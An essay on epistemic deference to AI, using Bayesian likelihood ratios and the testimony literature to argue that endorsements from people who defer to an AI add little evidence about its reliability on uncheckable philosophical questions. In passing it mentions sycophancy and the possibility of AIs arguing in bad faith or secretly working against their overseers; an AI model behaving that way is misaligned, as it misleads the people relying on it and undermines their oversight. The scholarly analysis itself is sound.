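# Deferring to an AI that reasons better than we do, and why deferential endorsements do not confirm its reliability

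## The problem and the ideas needed to state it

To defer to someone is to adopt their judgment because it is theirs, rather than because one has assessed the grounds for it. Patients defer when they believe a diagnosis they could not have made, and judges defer when they accept a chemist's report. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and justified belief, have written a great deal about when deference is reasonable. Now that AI systems outperform specialists at some tasks, philosophers and AI researchers ask when it is reasonable to defer to AI. People who defer often state the opinion as their own, so whoever hears them also has to work out how much their agreement supports it.

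Suppose an AI writes an argument about personal identity, concluding that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an exact duplicate somewhere else. No experiment or answer key can settle whether this is right, and philosophers have long disagreed about such cases. Twenty philosophers read the argument and eighteen endorse it, meaning that they say they agree with it. A third party who is not a philosopher knows the AI's conclusion and the count. What may she conclude about whether the person survives, and about how reliably the AI answers questions like this one?

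Agreement from eighteen out of twenty philosophers would be remarkable on a question that normally splits the profession. But the third party would see the same number whether the eighteen had gone through the argument line by line, tried to break it and failed, or had already decided that this AI reasons better than they do and gone along with its conclusion.

### Taking someone's word and being persuaded

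Philosophers use the word testimony for what a speaker tells us, and they study how we can learn from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* starts from a pair of cases. A friend you know to be a reliable sports reporter tells you that your team won last night, and you believe her. A stranger tells you the same, and you believe him too. You saw the game in neither case. Your belief looks better founded in the first only because you know more about the speaker. (Whether a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, or merely no reasons for doubt, is an old dispute.)

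Some speakers are not only reliable but also better placed than the hearer to get at the truth. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, adopts the philosopher Christoph Jäger's definition of such an epistemic authority. The authority must be in a much better position than the hearer in a given domain, at a given time and for a given goal, such as forming true beliefs. It must also be able and prepared to help the hearer reach that goal, and the hearer must correctly believe all this. Authority in this sense depends on who the hearer is, so a second-year medical student can be an authority for her grandfather but not for her professor. Some philosophers hold that an authority must have beliefs, which would rule out many machines. To Lange, this requirement looks mistaken because some AI systems already plainly serve as authorities, for instance in reading medical scans. Philosophers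 also disagree about whether a person who has found an authority should let its judgment replace their own reasons or weigh it along with them.

Being persuaded by an AI's argument is different from deferring to the AI. A persuaded philosopher believes the conclusion because of the premises and the steps, and she would have the same reasons if she had found the pages on a train. If she learns tomorrow that the AI is badly unreliable on such topics, she may want to recheck a step or two, but she still has her grounds, whereas a philosopher who took the AI's word has lost hers. If the AI had argued that the person does *not* survive, the persuaded philosopher would have examined that argument and perhaps rejected it, while the other would have endorsed it. An endorsement is deferential when the endorser gives it out of trust in the source and would have given it whatever the source had said,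 within a wide range.

Most real endorsements rest partly on evaluating the work itself and partly on trusting the process that produced it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives two examples in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), an essay on whether AIs could take over AI safety research. One can evaluate a string theory textbook by reading it and trying to follow the claims, or by looking at who the professors are and what peer review it went through. People usually do some of both, and each method relies on the other. In the second example, a detective believes Bob's alibi because the story is detailed and consistent, and Bob probably couldn't invent one that good. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same detail would be much weaker evidence. So even a reader who attends only to the argument assumes that its author could not easily have made a false conclusion look this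 good.

Readers may not notice how much they are trusting. A philosopher who checked five steps of an argument and took the sixth on trust can sincerely report that the argument persuaded her. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) quotes Eric Schwitzgebel at length on this kind of trust. He grants that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it. But readers have limited attention and expertise, so they also use what he calls evidence about evidence, such as the author's competence or the journal's standards, to decide how far to trust the details. He also warns that nodding along to a text is a very different mental act from producing the reasoning. One commenter on the post found that, with a hard passage by an AI, he could not tell whether the effort of understanding it would be worthwhile. He then realized he had always assumed that difficult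 passages by human authors were coherent.

### Credence, odds, likelihood ratios and screening off

The standard way to measure how much evidence an endorsement provides comes from probability theory. A medical example shows all the parts of this measure.

A *credence* is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Suppose one in ten patients with a certain cough has a certain infection. If a doctor knows nothing about her patient except that he has the cough, her credence that he has the infection should be 0.1. *Odds* are the ratio of the credence that a claim is true to the credence that it is false. Here the odds are 0.1 to 0.9, or 1 to 9.

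Now a test comes back positive. It gives a positive result for 90% of infected patients and 10% of uninfected ones. The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is its probability if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false, so for this result it is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. The rule for changing one's mind is then a multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The rule follows from Bayes' theorem, which says that the probability of a claim H given evidence E is P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E), where P(E | H) is the probability of E if H is true. Dividing this formula by the same formula for not-H cancels P(E) and gives the rule. In the patient's case, multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9 by 9 gives 9 to 9, or even odds, so the doctor's credence rises from 0.1 to 0.5.

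Evidence supports a hypothesis when it is more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* sums up the central idea a little less exactly, as the principle that data confirm a hypothesis if its truth makes them probable. A positive test result could be very probable for sick patients and still be worthless, if healthy patients got one just as often. The same encyclopedia's *Inductive Logic* says more exactly that evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 undermines no competitor and leaves the odds unchanged.

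The last idea is *screening off*. One piece of evidence screens off another if, once you know the first, the second adds no evidence about the question. For example, a nurse copies a test result into a patient's file. If the nurse copies faithfully, the note "positive" is good evidence of infection for someone who has seen only the file, with a likelihood ratio of about 9. But a doctor who has already seen the positive laboratory slip learns nothing more about the infection from the note. Given that slip, the nurse would write "positive" with the same probability, say 99%, whether or not the patient is infected, so the note's likelihood ratio is 0.99 / 0.99 = 1. A doctor who forgot this and multiplied by 9 twice, once for the slip and once for the note, would arrive at odds of 9 to 1, a credence of 0.9, when the single test supports only 0.5.

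### Why good reasons to defer make an endorsement weaker

A philosopher who defers to the AI is in the same position as the nurse. The third party already knows what the AI concluded, and a deferential endorsement only repeats it. A philosopher who judges the argument for herself is more like a second test, though not a fully independent one, since she has read the AI's case and may have been shown nothing else.

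Some invented figures show how the two combine. Suppose a philosopher who judges for herself would endorse an argument like this one 80% of the time if its conclusion is true and 40% of the time if it is false, while a philosopher who defers would endorse it every time. The third party cannot tell which kind of philosopher she is looking at, so she has to average over both.

| Chance that the philosopher deferred | Endorses if the claim is true | Endorses if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio |
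|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 2.00 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.29 |
| 90% | 0.98 | 0.94 | 1.04 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A philosopher moves down the table mostly because she has good reasons to defer. If the AI has an excellent reputation for philosophical reasoning, a philosopher who knows her own limits will reasonably give its opinion more weight and her own less. But the better her reasons to defer, the less evidence her endorsement adds. A community that responded perfectly to the AI's merits could produce unanimous endorsements that add almost no evidence beyond the AI's own word.

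The claim may still be very probable. If the AI is an excellent judge, its word alone is strong evidence, and the third party can rely on it without counting philosophers. But she still needs to find out whether the AI is an excellent judge. She can't learn this from the eighteen endorsements, because philosophers who defer would have endorsed the AI's conclusion just as readily if their trust in it had been misplaced. If their trust rests on careful earlier vetting, it does carry some information about the AI, but that information existed before anyone read this argument.

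The 40% in the table is also open to doubt. It is how often an honest reader accepts a false conclusion, and it depends on the writer's skill. Carlsmith's point about Bob applies here. An AI that could argue equally well for either answer would raise that figure towards 80%, and then even philosophers who deferred to nobody would provide little evidence.

### Questions that people cannot check well

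The eighteen philosophers are invented, but something like their situation now exists. Goodsell and Thornley's *AI Philosophy Competition* (2026) invited essays on any philosophical topic, on condition that an AI did most of the writing. The announced judges include David Chalmers, John Hawthorne and Hilary Greaves. The deadline was 31 October 2026, and the results are due at the end of January. The organisers start from the premise that AI is exceptionally capable at mathematics and coding, but that nobody quite knows how good it is at philosophy. The judges will rank the essays, and it is easier to agree on a ranking than on whether the conclusions are true. Carlsmith notes that philosophers agree a fair amount on what counts as good work and much less on the answers.

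Such judgments matter far more in the scenario that Ryan Greenblatt described in February 2026 in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from Redwood Research, an organisation that works on the risks of advanced AI. He uses "deferring to AIs" to mean having them do virtually all of the work of building more capable and better aligned successors, managing outside risks such as rival AI projects, and making strategic decisions. An AI is "aligned", roughly, if it faithfully pursues what the people it works for want. Under full deference, people would trust the AIs with everything and would be in trouble if the AIs' aims turned out to be badly wrong. Deference can also be partial, in that people might trust AIs with research but keep strategy for themselves. Even under full deference, Greenblatt wants humans to keep the long-run decisions about values, such as how Earth should be governed.

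This use of the word is wider than the one defined above, since it covers handing over work as well as adopting opinions. But people who let an AI choose the strategy because they cannot assess its reasons have, in effect, also adopted its judgment about which strategy is best.

Greenblatt recommends this with reservations. He thinks avoiding deference will become less feasible as AIs improve, but that deferring in a rush would carry huge risks and having more time would be much better. For most of his essay, he sets aside the danger that the AIs are secretly working against people and asks what else they would need. He answers that they would need good judgment where feedback is poor or absent, including on messy and "philosophically loaded" work. For example, an AI managing AI risk would have to choose an overall strategy or a theory of rational decision to act on, and no result would come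 in time to show if it had chosen badly.

More careful checking does not solve this problem. Greenblatt expects that in some of the relevant fields, reviewing a project worth several years of work would take people many months or years, because verifying the work is not much easier than doing it. In philosophy and similar work, it may be impossible to reach a highly accurate verdict, however much effort people put in. Tests of an AI's judgment would then rest on human judgment that may be poor, and developers who tune an AI until it passes may end up with one that approximates human opinion, including its mistakes. Greenblatt thinks researchers could get at least some evidence of whether this is happening. He is also less worried than others about the massive disagreement among safety researchers. He guesses that judgment on the level of several thoughtful people in the field, who disagree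 with one another a great deal, would be good enough. It is hard to say what could confirm that guess other than more judgment of the same kind.

At one point he suggests seeing whether the AIs can make a compelling case that deferring to them would be safe, and giving that case less weight to account for the chance that they are arguing in bad faith. This has the same structure as the example of the twenty philosophers, except that the claim at issue is now the AIs' own trustworthiness.

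Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. Some fields have a clear number to improve, such as how well a model predicts text. In what he calls normal science, researchers can test their ideas with experiments or check them with formal methods such as mathematical proof. In conceptual research they can do neither, and can only think about the work and argue about it. His main example is philosophy, but he also includes futurism and some political debate. The categories depend on how the work is evaluated, not on the kind of talent it takes, so Einstein's work on relativity isn't conceptual in this sense, because it made predictions and its mathematics could be checked.

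Much alignment research is testable. When researchers report that a model trained to write insecure code starts to misbehave in unrelated conversations, others can repeat the experiment. Carlsmith's examples of conceptual alignment research include attempts to define agency, early analyses of how a trained system might acquire goals of its own, and overall strategies and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Some worries about deceptive AIs that were once theoretical have since become testable, but a test helps only if it is available when people have to decide. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about handing testable research to AIs, and hopes that a great deal of it would help people judge the rest. He worries most about conceptual research, because people have a weak record of reaching agreement there. In a later essay, *Building AIs that do human-like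 philosophy* (January 2026), he expects AIs to face philosophical questions that humans cannot answer for them.

A careless endorsement of a testable result does limited harm, since the next experiment may expose the mistake. For a conceptual claim, the considered agreement of competent people is almost the only check, and it stops working if those people have come to rely on the AI whose claim they are supposed to assess.

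## Deciding whether the AI is the better judge of this question

A philosopher reading the AI's essay on personal identity has good reason to defer only if the AI is more likely than she is to be right about whether the person survives. She needs grounds for thinking that its judgment on this question is better than her own unaided judgment by enough to matter. The AI's brilliance at mathematics does not establish this, nor does its knowing more philosophy than most people. She also needs to believe that the essay gives the AI's best judgment, because even an excellent judge is no help when arguing for an assigned side. Her grounds must be independent of the AI and of people who have already taken its word, because relying on either would mean trusting the AI on its own recommendation.

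### What makes a source an authority

Linda Zagzebski leaves the comparison to the person who defers. Her test, quoted in Jäger's *Epistemic Authority* (2022), is that I should take someone as an authority when I conscientiously judge that believing what she believes is more likely to give me the truth than trying to figure it out myself. Judging conscientiously means using one's faculties as well as one can to reach the truth. In her variant of the test, the borrowed belief must be more likely to survive my own conscientious reflection. This variant seems well suited to questions without an answer key, because a person can at least check whether a belief holds up when she thinks it over. But Jennifer Lackey objects that someone who grew up among white supremacists may conscientiously choose a white supremacist as his authority, and the beliefs he adopts may survive all the reflection he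 is capable of.

Jäger's own definition, which Lange borrows for AI, avoids this result by requiring that the hearer be right that the authority is superior. The supremacist's follower is then mistaken about who is an authority. Jäger also wants the gap to be substantial. If one person is right 80% of the time and another 78%, he would not normally call the first an authority for the second. He admits that a better definition does nothing to solve the practical problem that people often choose badly whom to defer to.

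Another definition, from Bokros (2021), puts the comparison in terms of credences. A source is an authority for me about a claim if I judge that its expected accuracy on that claim is higher than mine would be without following it. A common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, squares the distance between a credence and the truth, so lower scores are better. Suppose an AI attaches a credence of 0.9 to every answer it gives. If it is right nine times in ten, its average score is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. If it is right only six times in ten, its average score is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. Someone who gives every answer a credence of 0.5 scores 0.25. So an overconfident AI can be right more than half the time and still be a worse source to follow than someone who assigns 0.5 to everything.

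Bokros's definition applies to single claims rather than whole fields, so an AI might be an authority for a philosopher on what Derek Parfit wrote about duplication but not on whether he was right.

The AI counts as an authority under Zagzebski's and Bokros's definitions once the deferring philosophers make the required judgment about it. The third party who counts their endorsements wants to know whether that judgment is correct, and only Jäger's definition requires it to be correct.

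Authority in all these senses is relative to a hearer, unlike expertise. Jäger repeats an example in which a grandmother is an authority for her grandchild on how fish breathe, though she knows very little zoology. A leading specialist who cannot or will not help anyone else is an expert but not an authority in Jäger's sense. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, defines an expert as someone who has many true beliefs in a domain and the skill to apply them successfully to new questions. He distinguishes a field's primary questions, such as whether a person survives duplication, from its secondary questions, which are about the existing arguments and what prominent researchers think of them. He allows that someone who has mastered only the secondary questions may count as an expert in a weak sense.

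An AI that can lay out every published position on personal identity, with the standard objections to each, is an expert in this weak sense, but deferring to it about survival requires expertise in the strong sense. The two are easy to confuse because a reader of the essay can see the AI's command of the literature but can only guess whether it has the stronger expertise.

### What a layperson can go on

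Goldman's paper concerns a novice who hears two experts disagree and lacks the knowledge to settle the matter herself. He lists five kinds of evidence she might use, two of which consist of what other people say about the experts or their claims.

| Kind of evidence | Is it other people's say-so? | What it could be for an AI's essay |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments, and how each deals with the other's | No | The essay, and the AI's replies to objections |
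| Agreement from further experts | Yes | Endorsements by philosophers or by other AIs |
| Appraisals of the experts by "meta-experts", including credentials | Yes | Prizes, reviews and ratings by human judges |
| The experts' interests and biases | No | The developer's interests, and the behaviour that training rewarded |
| Past track record | No, if she can check the answers herself | Its success on questions that have since been settled |

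Goldman thinks a novice usually can't follow the arguments well enough to be justified by them directly, but may still learn something from watching the debate. If one expert rebuts every point and the other rebuts none, the novice can reasonably take this as an inconclusive sign that the first knows more. Goldman considers quick, smooth replies a much weaker sign, because well-coached witnesses give them too. They are weaker still with a current AI, which can produce a fluent reply to nearly any objection within seconds. If it would do so whichever side it was on, the likelihood ratio of a fluent reply is close to 1.

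Credentials are a form of say-so because, as Goldman points out, established authorities give them to people who have mastered the methods and propositions those authorities already accept. A prize for the best AI-written essay would show the third party that the judges admired it. Like the eighteen endorsements, the prize would not help her much if the judges already relied on the AI. Agreement among several AIs raises a similar doubt. Goldman notes that two people in one field often share a view because someone else influenced both, even if they never influenced each other. AI models that learned from much the same text may agree for the same kind of reason.

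Evidence about interests is often easier for an outsider to get. Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. A novice can draw a lesson from these figures without knowing any oncology. For language models, the obvious worry is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (Bell 2026), a master's thesis on how epistemologists should treat AI, lists sycophancy among the traits that bear on whether relying on a model is justified. A philosopher who finds that the AI agrees with her view of duplication should ask whether it would also have agreed with someone who held the opposite view.

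Goldman thinks that track records may be a novice's best evidence. He argues that even a novice who cannot answer questions in the field can sometimes tell which past answers were right, because a question can be out of her reach at one time and easy at another. In 2000, only someone with astronomical training could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to tell. If someone's predictions of this kind keep coming true, the novice can infer that the person has some special way of knowing, even if she doesn't understand it and hasn't asked other experts. The main argument for complete deference, that copying a source with a better record raises your success rate to its level, presupposes a record that a novice can check in this way.

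Because the twenty philosophers are not novices, they can also use direct calibration, a method Goldman takes from Philip Kitcher, in which a scientist uses her own opinions to assess a colleague's authority. This works well for finding her peers, but less well for finding her superiors. A philosopher who grades the AI against her own views would give a copy of herself a perfect score and mark down a better judge wherever it is right and she is wrong. She gets stronger evidence when the AI points out a slip in her reasoning that she can then see for herself. Many such cases would show that the AI catches slips she misses, but they would be weaker evidence about its judgment in disputes where both sides have found all the slips and still disagree.

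Jäger reports Thomas Grundmann's suggestion that laypeople can also reject a supposed authority when other authorities disagree with it, when it makes logical mistakes, or when its claims conflict with what is known in other disciplines. A doctor who used to give sensible advice but now prescribes 4,000 pills a day is no longer an authority. But a mistaken source can pass all these tests. If two philosophers hold incompatible views on personal identity, at least one of them is wrong, yet both may be consistent, have distinguished allies, and accept all of physics and biology.

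### Can an AI be an authority at all?

If an authority must have beliefs, and language models have none, then all this evidence is irrelevant to them. Rico Hauswald rejected that requirement in a 2025 article. *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (Mizrahi, 2025) sets out Hauswald's reasoning before attacking it. Hauswald finds that people relate to language models in much the way novices relate to human authorities. He responds by changing the definition of authority, rather than by denying that the models are authorities or granting that they have beliefs. On his account, deferring to a system means treating its outputs as signs of the truth that are strong enough for one to adopt the belief they suggest. The outputs are suitable for this if they are reliably related to the truth.

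Bell objects that this definition is too broad. A tree's rings reliably indicate its age, so they would count as an authority on it. He proposes keeping the old concepts as they are and reasoning about an AI as if it were a human witness, wherever their differences don't affect the question. To choose between two AIs, he would apply Goldman's criteria of consensus, track record and bias, because these bear on whether a source is likely to be right.

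The tree rings are less of a problem for someone deciding whether to defer than Bell suggests. A forester is right to go by the rings, whatever philosophers call them. The example is more useful for showing what we lack in philosophy. Rings track age because a tree in a seasonal climate usually adds one a year. Nobody has a comparable explanation of why an AI's outputs on personal identity would track the truth.

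Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) deny in *Experts or Authorities?* that predictive accuracy can give an AI genuine expertise. They draw on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge by the abilities and intellectual character of the knower. On a view like this, a system could predict extremely well and still lack the understanding that makes someone an expert. A patient may not care about that lack if the predictions are good enough. Understanding starts to matter when the question is unlike any used to test the system, because it lets an expert adapt to a new case.

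Mizrahi's first argument uses a notion from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Philosophy News explains it by contrast with lying: a liar cares enough about the truth to hide it, whereas someone who talks bullshit, in Frankfurt's sense, is indifferent to whether what he says is true. Many philosophers have argued that language models produce bullshit in this sense. If so, Mizrahi argues, their outputs do not deserve the respect we give to an authority. Wyatt, in *Output first*, proposes that the debate should set Frankfurt's account aside and look squarely at the quality of what the models produce. Hauswald's reply to Mizrahi, which appeared in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, has the title *Why Shouldn't There be Reliable "Bullshit Machines"?*

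Hauswald's question is fair. A chess program is indifferent to truth and still finds the best move, because its programmers could measure how often it won. Similarly, when a model learns mathematics by having a program check its answers, the training favors correct answers even though the model may not care about truth. No such checker exists for personal identity. If the model was trained on human approval instead, it was rewarded for whatever readers found convincing, so a system indifferent to truth would have learned to be convincing. The charge of indifference is therefore fairly strong on questions without answer keys, though weak on the rest, even for a philosopher who doesn't care whether machines have attitudes.

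Mizrahi also argues that a language model can't be an authority because it can't take responsibility for its outputs. Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, hold that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief or an action only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. That goes too far if it means that a well-tested scanner gives a doctor no reason to believe a patient has a tumour until someone accepts responsibility for the result. But responsibility is some evidence of reliability, because a philosopher who publishes under her own name risks her reputation and so has a reason to check her work. People don't need this assurance when they have measured a source's reliability, but they haven't measured the AI's reliability on the question of survival.

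Lange accepts that AIs can be authorities but makes deference conditional on such measurement. One of his rules is that users should withhold or revisit deference when a question lies outside the domain in which the AI has proved reliable. If only a record on the same kind of question counts as proof, the rule excludes deference on most of philosophy, however capable AIs become. It would permit some deference there if success in one domain can be evidence of reliability in another.

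### From questions with answers to questions without them

Carl Shulman has proposed using AIs' success on questions people can check to choose which AIs to trust on questions people can't. Bentham's Bulldog describes the plan in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, and calls it arguably the most promising way to get AIs to reason well about philosophy. Developers would build several superintelligent AIs, each with a different "epistemic constitution", or broad policy for forming beliefs. The constitutions could differ in how much weight they give intuitions, whether they trust intuitions about particular cases more than those about general principles, how they trade simplicity against fit with the data, and how they extend lessons from empirical evidence to other matters. The developers would then see which constitutions do best in mathematics,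 physical science, forecasting and other fields where people can check the answers. They would put the uncheckable questions to the AIs with those constitutions and trust what they say. Bentham's Bulldog adds that developers could blend the views of the best few, so that the quirks of a single constitution do less harm.

The plan assumes that ways of forming beliefs that succeed on checkable questions also succeed on uncheckable ones. A constitution's success on the first kind has to predict its success on the second strongly enough that the winner is a better judge than the people consulting it. Being better at philosophy than the other constitutions is not enough.

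Bentham's Bulldog supports the assumption by comparing AIs with people. We know many things that we cannot directly verify, such as that the universe did not begin five minutes ago with a false appearance of age. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproduction, and the general reasoning ability that came with this turned out to work on philosophy too. Selecting an AI for success in science might also give it a reasoning ability that works on philosophy. He also expects superintelligent AIs to be free of some biases that distort human intuition, such as our failure to register the size of a problem when we cannot picture it.

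Nearly everybody agrees on his example, the age of the universe. The comparison with people is less encouraging on contested questions, because evolution gave the philosophers on both sides the same general ability, and they have used it to reach opposite conclusions.

Bentham's Bulldog himself raises a deeper difficulty, which is that reasoning well may not be enough without the right starting intuitions. Suppose two constitutions handle data alike and differ only in how they treat intuitions about imaginary cases. One trusts the common feeling that a duplicate built somewhere else is somebody new. The other discounts that feeling and prefers the simplest theory, on which a person continues wherever their memories and character do. They may make the same predictions about every experiment and prove the same theorems. Their scores on checkable questions would then be equally probable whichever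 of them was right about survival, so the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the scores would provide no evidence about which was right. Shulman's contest can therefore eliminate constitutions that reason badly about everything, but it can't choose between two that differ only on questions nobody can check.

How often this happens is partly an empirical question, but evidence is hard to get. Bentham's Bulldog rates the philosophical answers of current models above those of most undergraduates and below those of doctoral students. This is one reader's impression of how well the models argue, not a measure of how often they are right. If an AI disagrees with the answer key to a physics problem, people can redo the calculation to find out which is wrong. If a question can't be checked, the only answer key is expert opinion, so an AI that judged better than the experts would be marked wrong wherever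 it disagreed with them.

Suppose researchers show an AI many pairs of philosophical arguments, ask it which in each pair is better, and compare its choices with an expert's. The AI agrees with the expert 58% of the time, while a second expert agrees with the first 82% of the time.

A rough calculation counts against the idea that the AI disagrees with the experts because it is a better judge. It assumes that the two experts are equally reliable, and that they and the AI make mistakes independently. The experts agree with each other 82% of the time, so each is right 90% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). A perfect judge would agree with an expert 90% of the time, more often than the experts agree with each other. An AI that agrees with an expert only 58% of the time would be right on 60% of the pairs (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58). The calculation fails if the experts share a blind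 spot, because a better judge would then score lower for disagreeing with their shared mistakes, and the scores would not reveal the blind spot.

None of this refutes Shulman's plan, but a test of its assumption should not depend on experts' opinions. Goldman's eclipse example suggests such a test. Researchers could pose questions that have only recently become testable, such as some about deceptive AIs, to AIs whose training data ended before the answers were known. They could then check whether the AIs that do best in mathematics and physics also do best on these questions. A strong correlation would support the assumption, but the test would not cover questions that never become testable, and starting intuitions may matter most on those.

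In the meantime, a philosopher can divide the question into parts. The AI's essay will contain logical steps, reports of what earlier philosophers held, and perhaps claims about the brain. People can check an AI's answers on such matters, and where its record is better than hers, she may reasonably let it overrule her. That will usually leave a premise or two that people can't check this way, such as the claim that a person goes wherever their memories and character go. Her own record on such premises may be poor. Where philosophers split evenly between two incompatible answers, at least half of them are wrong, so one picked at random has at best an even chance of being right. An AI would not have to be very good to beat that, but she has no record by which to judge whether it does.

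## Replacing your own reasons or weighing them

Suppose the philosopher had such a record, and it showed that the AI is right about questions like this one more often than she is. She would still have her own reasons, which might include a strong feeling that a duplicate built somewhere else is somebody new, or an objection to the essay's fourth step. One option, which philosophers call *preemption*, is to set these reasons aside and believe the AI's conclusion because the AI reached it. The alternative, the *total evidence view*, is to treat the AI's conclusion as a strong reason and weigh it together with her own.

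### From obeying orders to sharing beliefs

Preemption began as an idea about obedience. Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, wanted to explain how one person's order could give another a reason to act. As McMyler describes in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power* (2014), Raz answered that authorities perform a service by mediating between people and the reasons that already apply to them. Their orders both reflect those reasons and replace them. Suppose two business partners ask an arbitrator to settle a dispute, and she bases her ruling on the considerations they both present. A partner who then weighs those considerations again alongside the ruling has missed the point of asking her. He is also counting them twice, since the ruling already rests on them.

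Linda Zagzebski applied this account to belief in a 2012 book, which she defended in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014). In *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, Keren lists four theses that Zagzebski took from Raz.

| Thesis | Version for orders | Version for beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Content independence | I have a reason to obey because of who gave the order, whatever it tells me to do | I have a reason to share the belief because of who holds it, whatever it is |
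| Dependence | The order should rest on reasons that already apply to me | The authority should have formed the belief as I would if I were more conscientious |
| Preemption | The order takes the place of other reasons I have | The authority's belief replaces my other reasons on the question and does not merely join them |
| Normal justification | I am likely to act better on my reasons by obeying than by trying to follow them directly | I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by sharing the belief than by working it out myself |

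Because of content independence, believing on authority leads to deferential endorsements.

A person can replace a reason without forgetting it. Lackey, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, repeats Zagzebski's example of a driver at a red light. The driver is in a hurry and would hate to pay a fine, but if he accepts the law's authority, he stops because the light is red, without weighing his hurry against the fine.

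McMyler doubts that just holding a belief can make someone an authority. If I copy my neighbour's gardening, I'm not obeying her, because she hasn't told me to do anything. Zagzebski agrees that telling adds something important, but replies that someone who knows better than I do already knew better before speaking. For the same reason, she allows that a satellite navigation system can be an authority for a driver. On this view, an AI could be an authority without intending anything.

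Keren accepts preemption but thinks that Zagzebski borrowed too much from Raz. A government can create a new reason to drive on the left, but nobody can create a good reason to believe something just by asserting it, so an authority on what to believe can only pass on good reasons that it already has. Keren also denies that I am justified in believing an authority just because it is more reliable than I am. In his example, ignorant Al knows that he will probably get a question wrong, and that Sue, a second-year student, is only slightly less likely to. This doesn't justify Al in believing Sue. If someone asked how he knew the answer, it wouldn't be enough to reply that his other methods were even worse. An AI that did a few points better than chance on personal identity would be in Sue's position, even if the philosopher consulting it did no better than chance.

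Keren connects preemption with trust. Just as parents who fill the house with hidden cameras don't trust the babysitter, a hearer who insists on weighing all her own evidence as a precaution doesn't trust the speaker. Keren adds that when the speaker is an authority, and not just an ordinary trustworthy person, it is irresponsible for the hearer to rely on her own weighing. Jäger answers that trust comes in degrees. People can relax their precautions without abandoning them, and Keren does not say when it would be rational to abandon them. In *Making sense of epistemic authority*, Jarczewski (2025) asks what duties we would still have towards better-placed thinkers if we rejected preemption.

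### The track record argument

Even someone who accepts that the AI is better might prefer to give its view extra weight and keep her own reasons in play. Raz has an argument against this, and Zagzebski thinks that it works as well for beliefs as for actions:

1. On some range of questions, I make more mistakes than the authority does.
2. Suppose I make up my own mind first and then, where we differ, add some weight to the authority's answer because it knows better.
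3. Sometimes the extra weight makes me switch. Where I end up with the authority's answer, I make mistakes only as often as it does.
4. Sometimes the extra weight isn't enough and I keep my own answer. There I still make mistakes more often than the authority.
5. So my record overall is worse than the authority's, and I can bring it up to that level only by never letting my own judgment prevail.

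Lackey reports that Zagzebski also cites experiments in which people and rats predict whether a light will flash red or green. If green comes up 75% of the time, rats learn to always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People tend to guess green on 75% of the trials, and if their guesses are unrelated to the sequence, they are right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

Suppose an AI is right on 90% of the yes/no questions in some field, you are right on 70%, and "yes" and "no" are correct equally often. If your mistakes are independent of the AI's, then out of 1,000 questions you are both right on 630 and both wrong on 30. The AI alone is right on 270, and you alone on 70.

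Suppose instead that the AI has already given the proper weight to everything that led you to your answer. Your answer then adds no information to the AI's, and you are equally likely to agree with the AI whether it is right or wrong. Someone who is right 70% of the time would agree with it on 750 questions out of 1,000.

| | Your mistakes are independent | The AI has already used your reasons |
|---|---|---|
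| You agree with the AI | 660 questions, AI right on 630 (95%) | 750 questions, AI right on 675 (90%) |
| You disagree with the AI | 340 questions, AI right on 270 (79%) | 250 questions, AI right on 225 (90%) |

The percentages for independent mistakes also follow from likelihood ratios. The AI's answer has a ratio of 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, and yours has a ratio of 0.7 / 0.3 = 7/3. If you and the AI agree, multiplying the ratios gives odds of 21 to 1 that the shared answer is right. If you disagree, dividing the AI's ratio by yours gives odds of 27 to 7 in the AI's favour.

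In every cell of the table, the AI's answer is more likely to be right than yours. You get 900 questions right if you always accept it, but 800 if you overrule it in a random half of your disagreements. So Raz's conclusion about which answer to accept is correct here, and he even understates it. If your mistakes are independent of the AI's, you are right in only 70 of your 340 disagreements with it, or about 21%, far below your usual 70%.

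But this doesn't show that you should set your reasons aside. Lackey points out that someone who keeps her reasons but always finds that the authority's word outweighs them will have the same record as someone who replaces them.

The two policies recommend different credences. A person who weighs her own reasons along with the AI's will be about 95% sure when she agrees with the AI and 79% sure when she doesn't. A person who replaces her reasons will be 90% sure either way. If her mistakes are independent of the AI's, weighing gives the better Brier score, 0.084 against 0.090. If the AI has already used her reasons, weighing them again gives the worse score, 0.095 against 0.090. So the choice depends on whether her judgment contains anything that the AI's has missed, and we can't tell that from how good the AI is.

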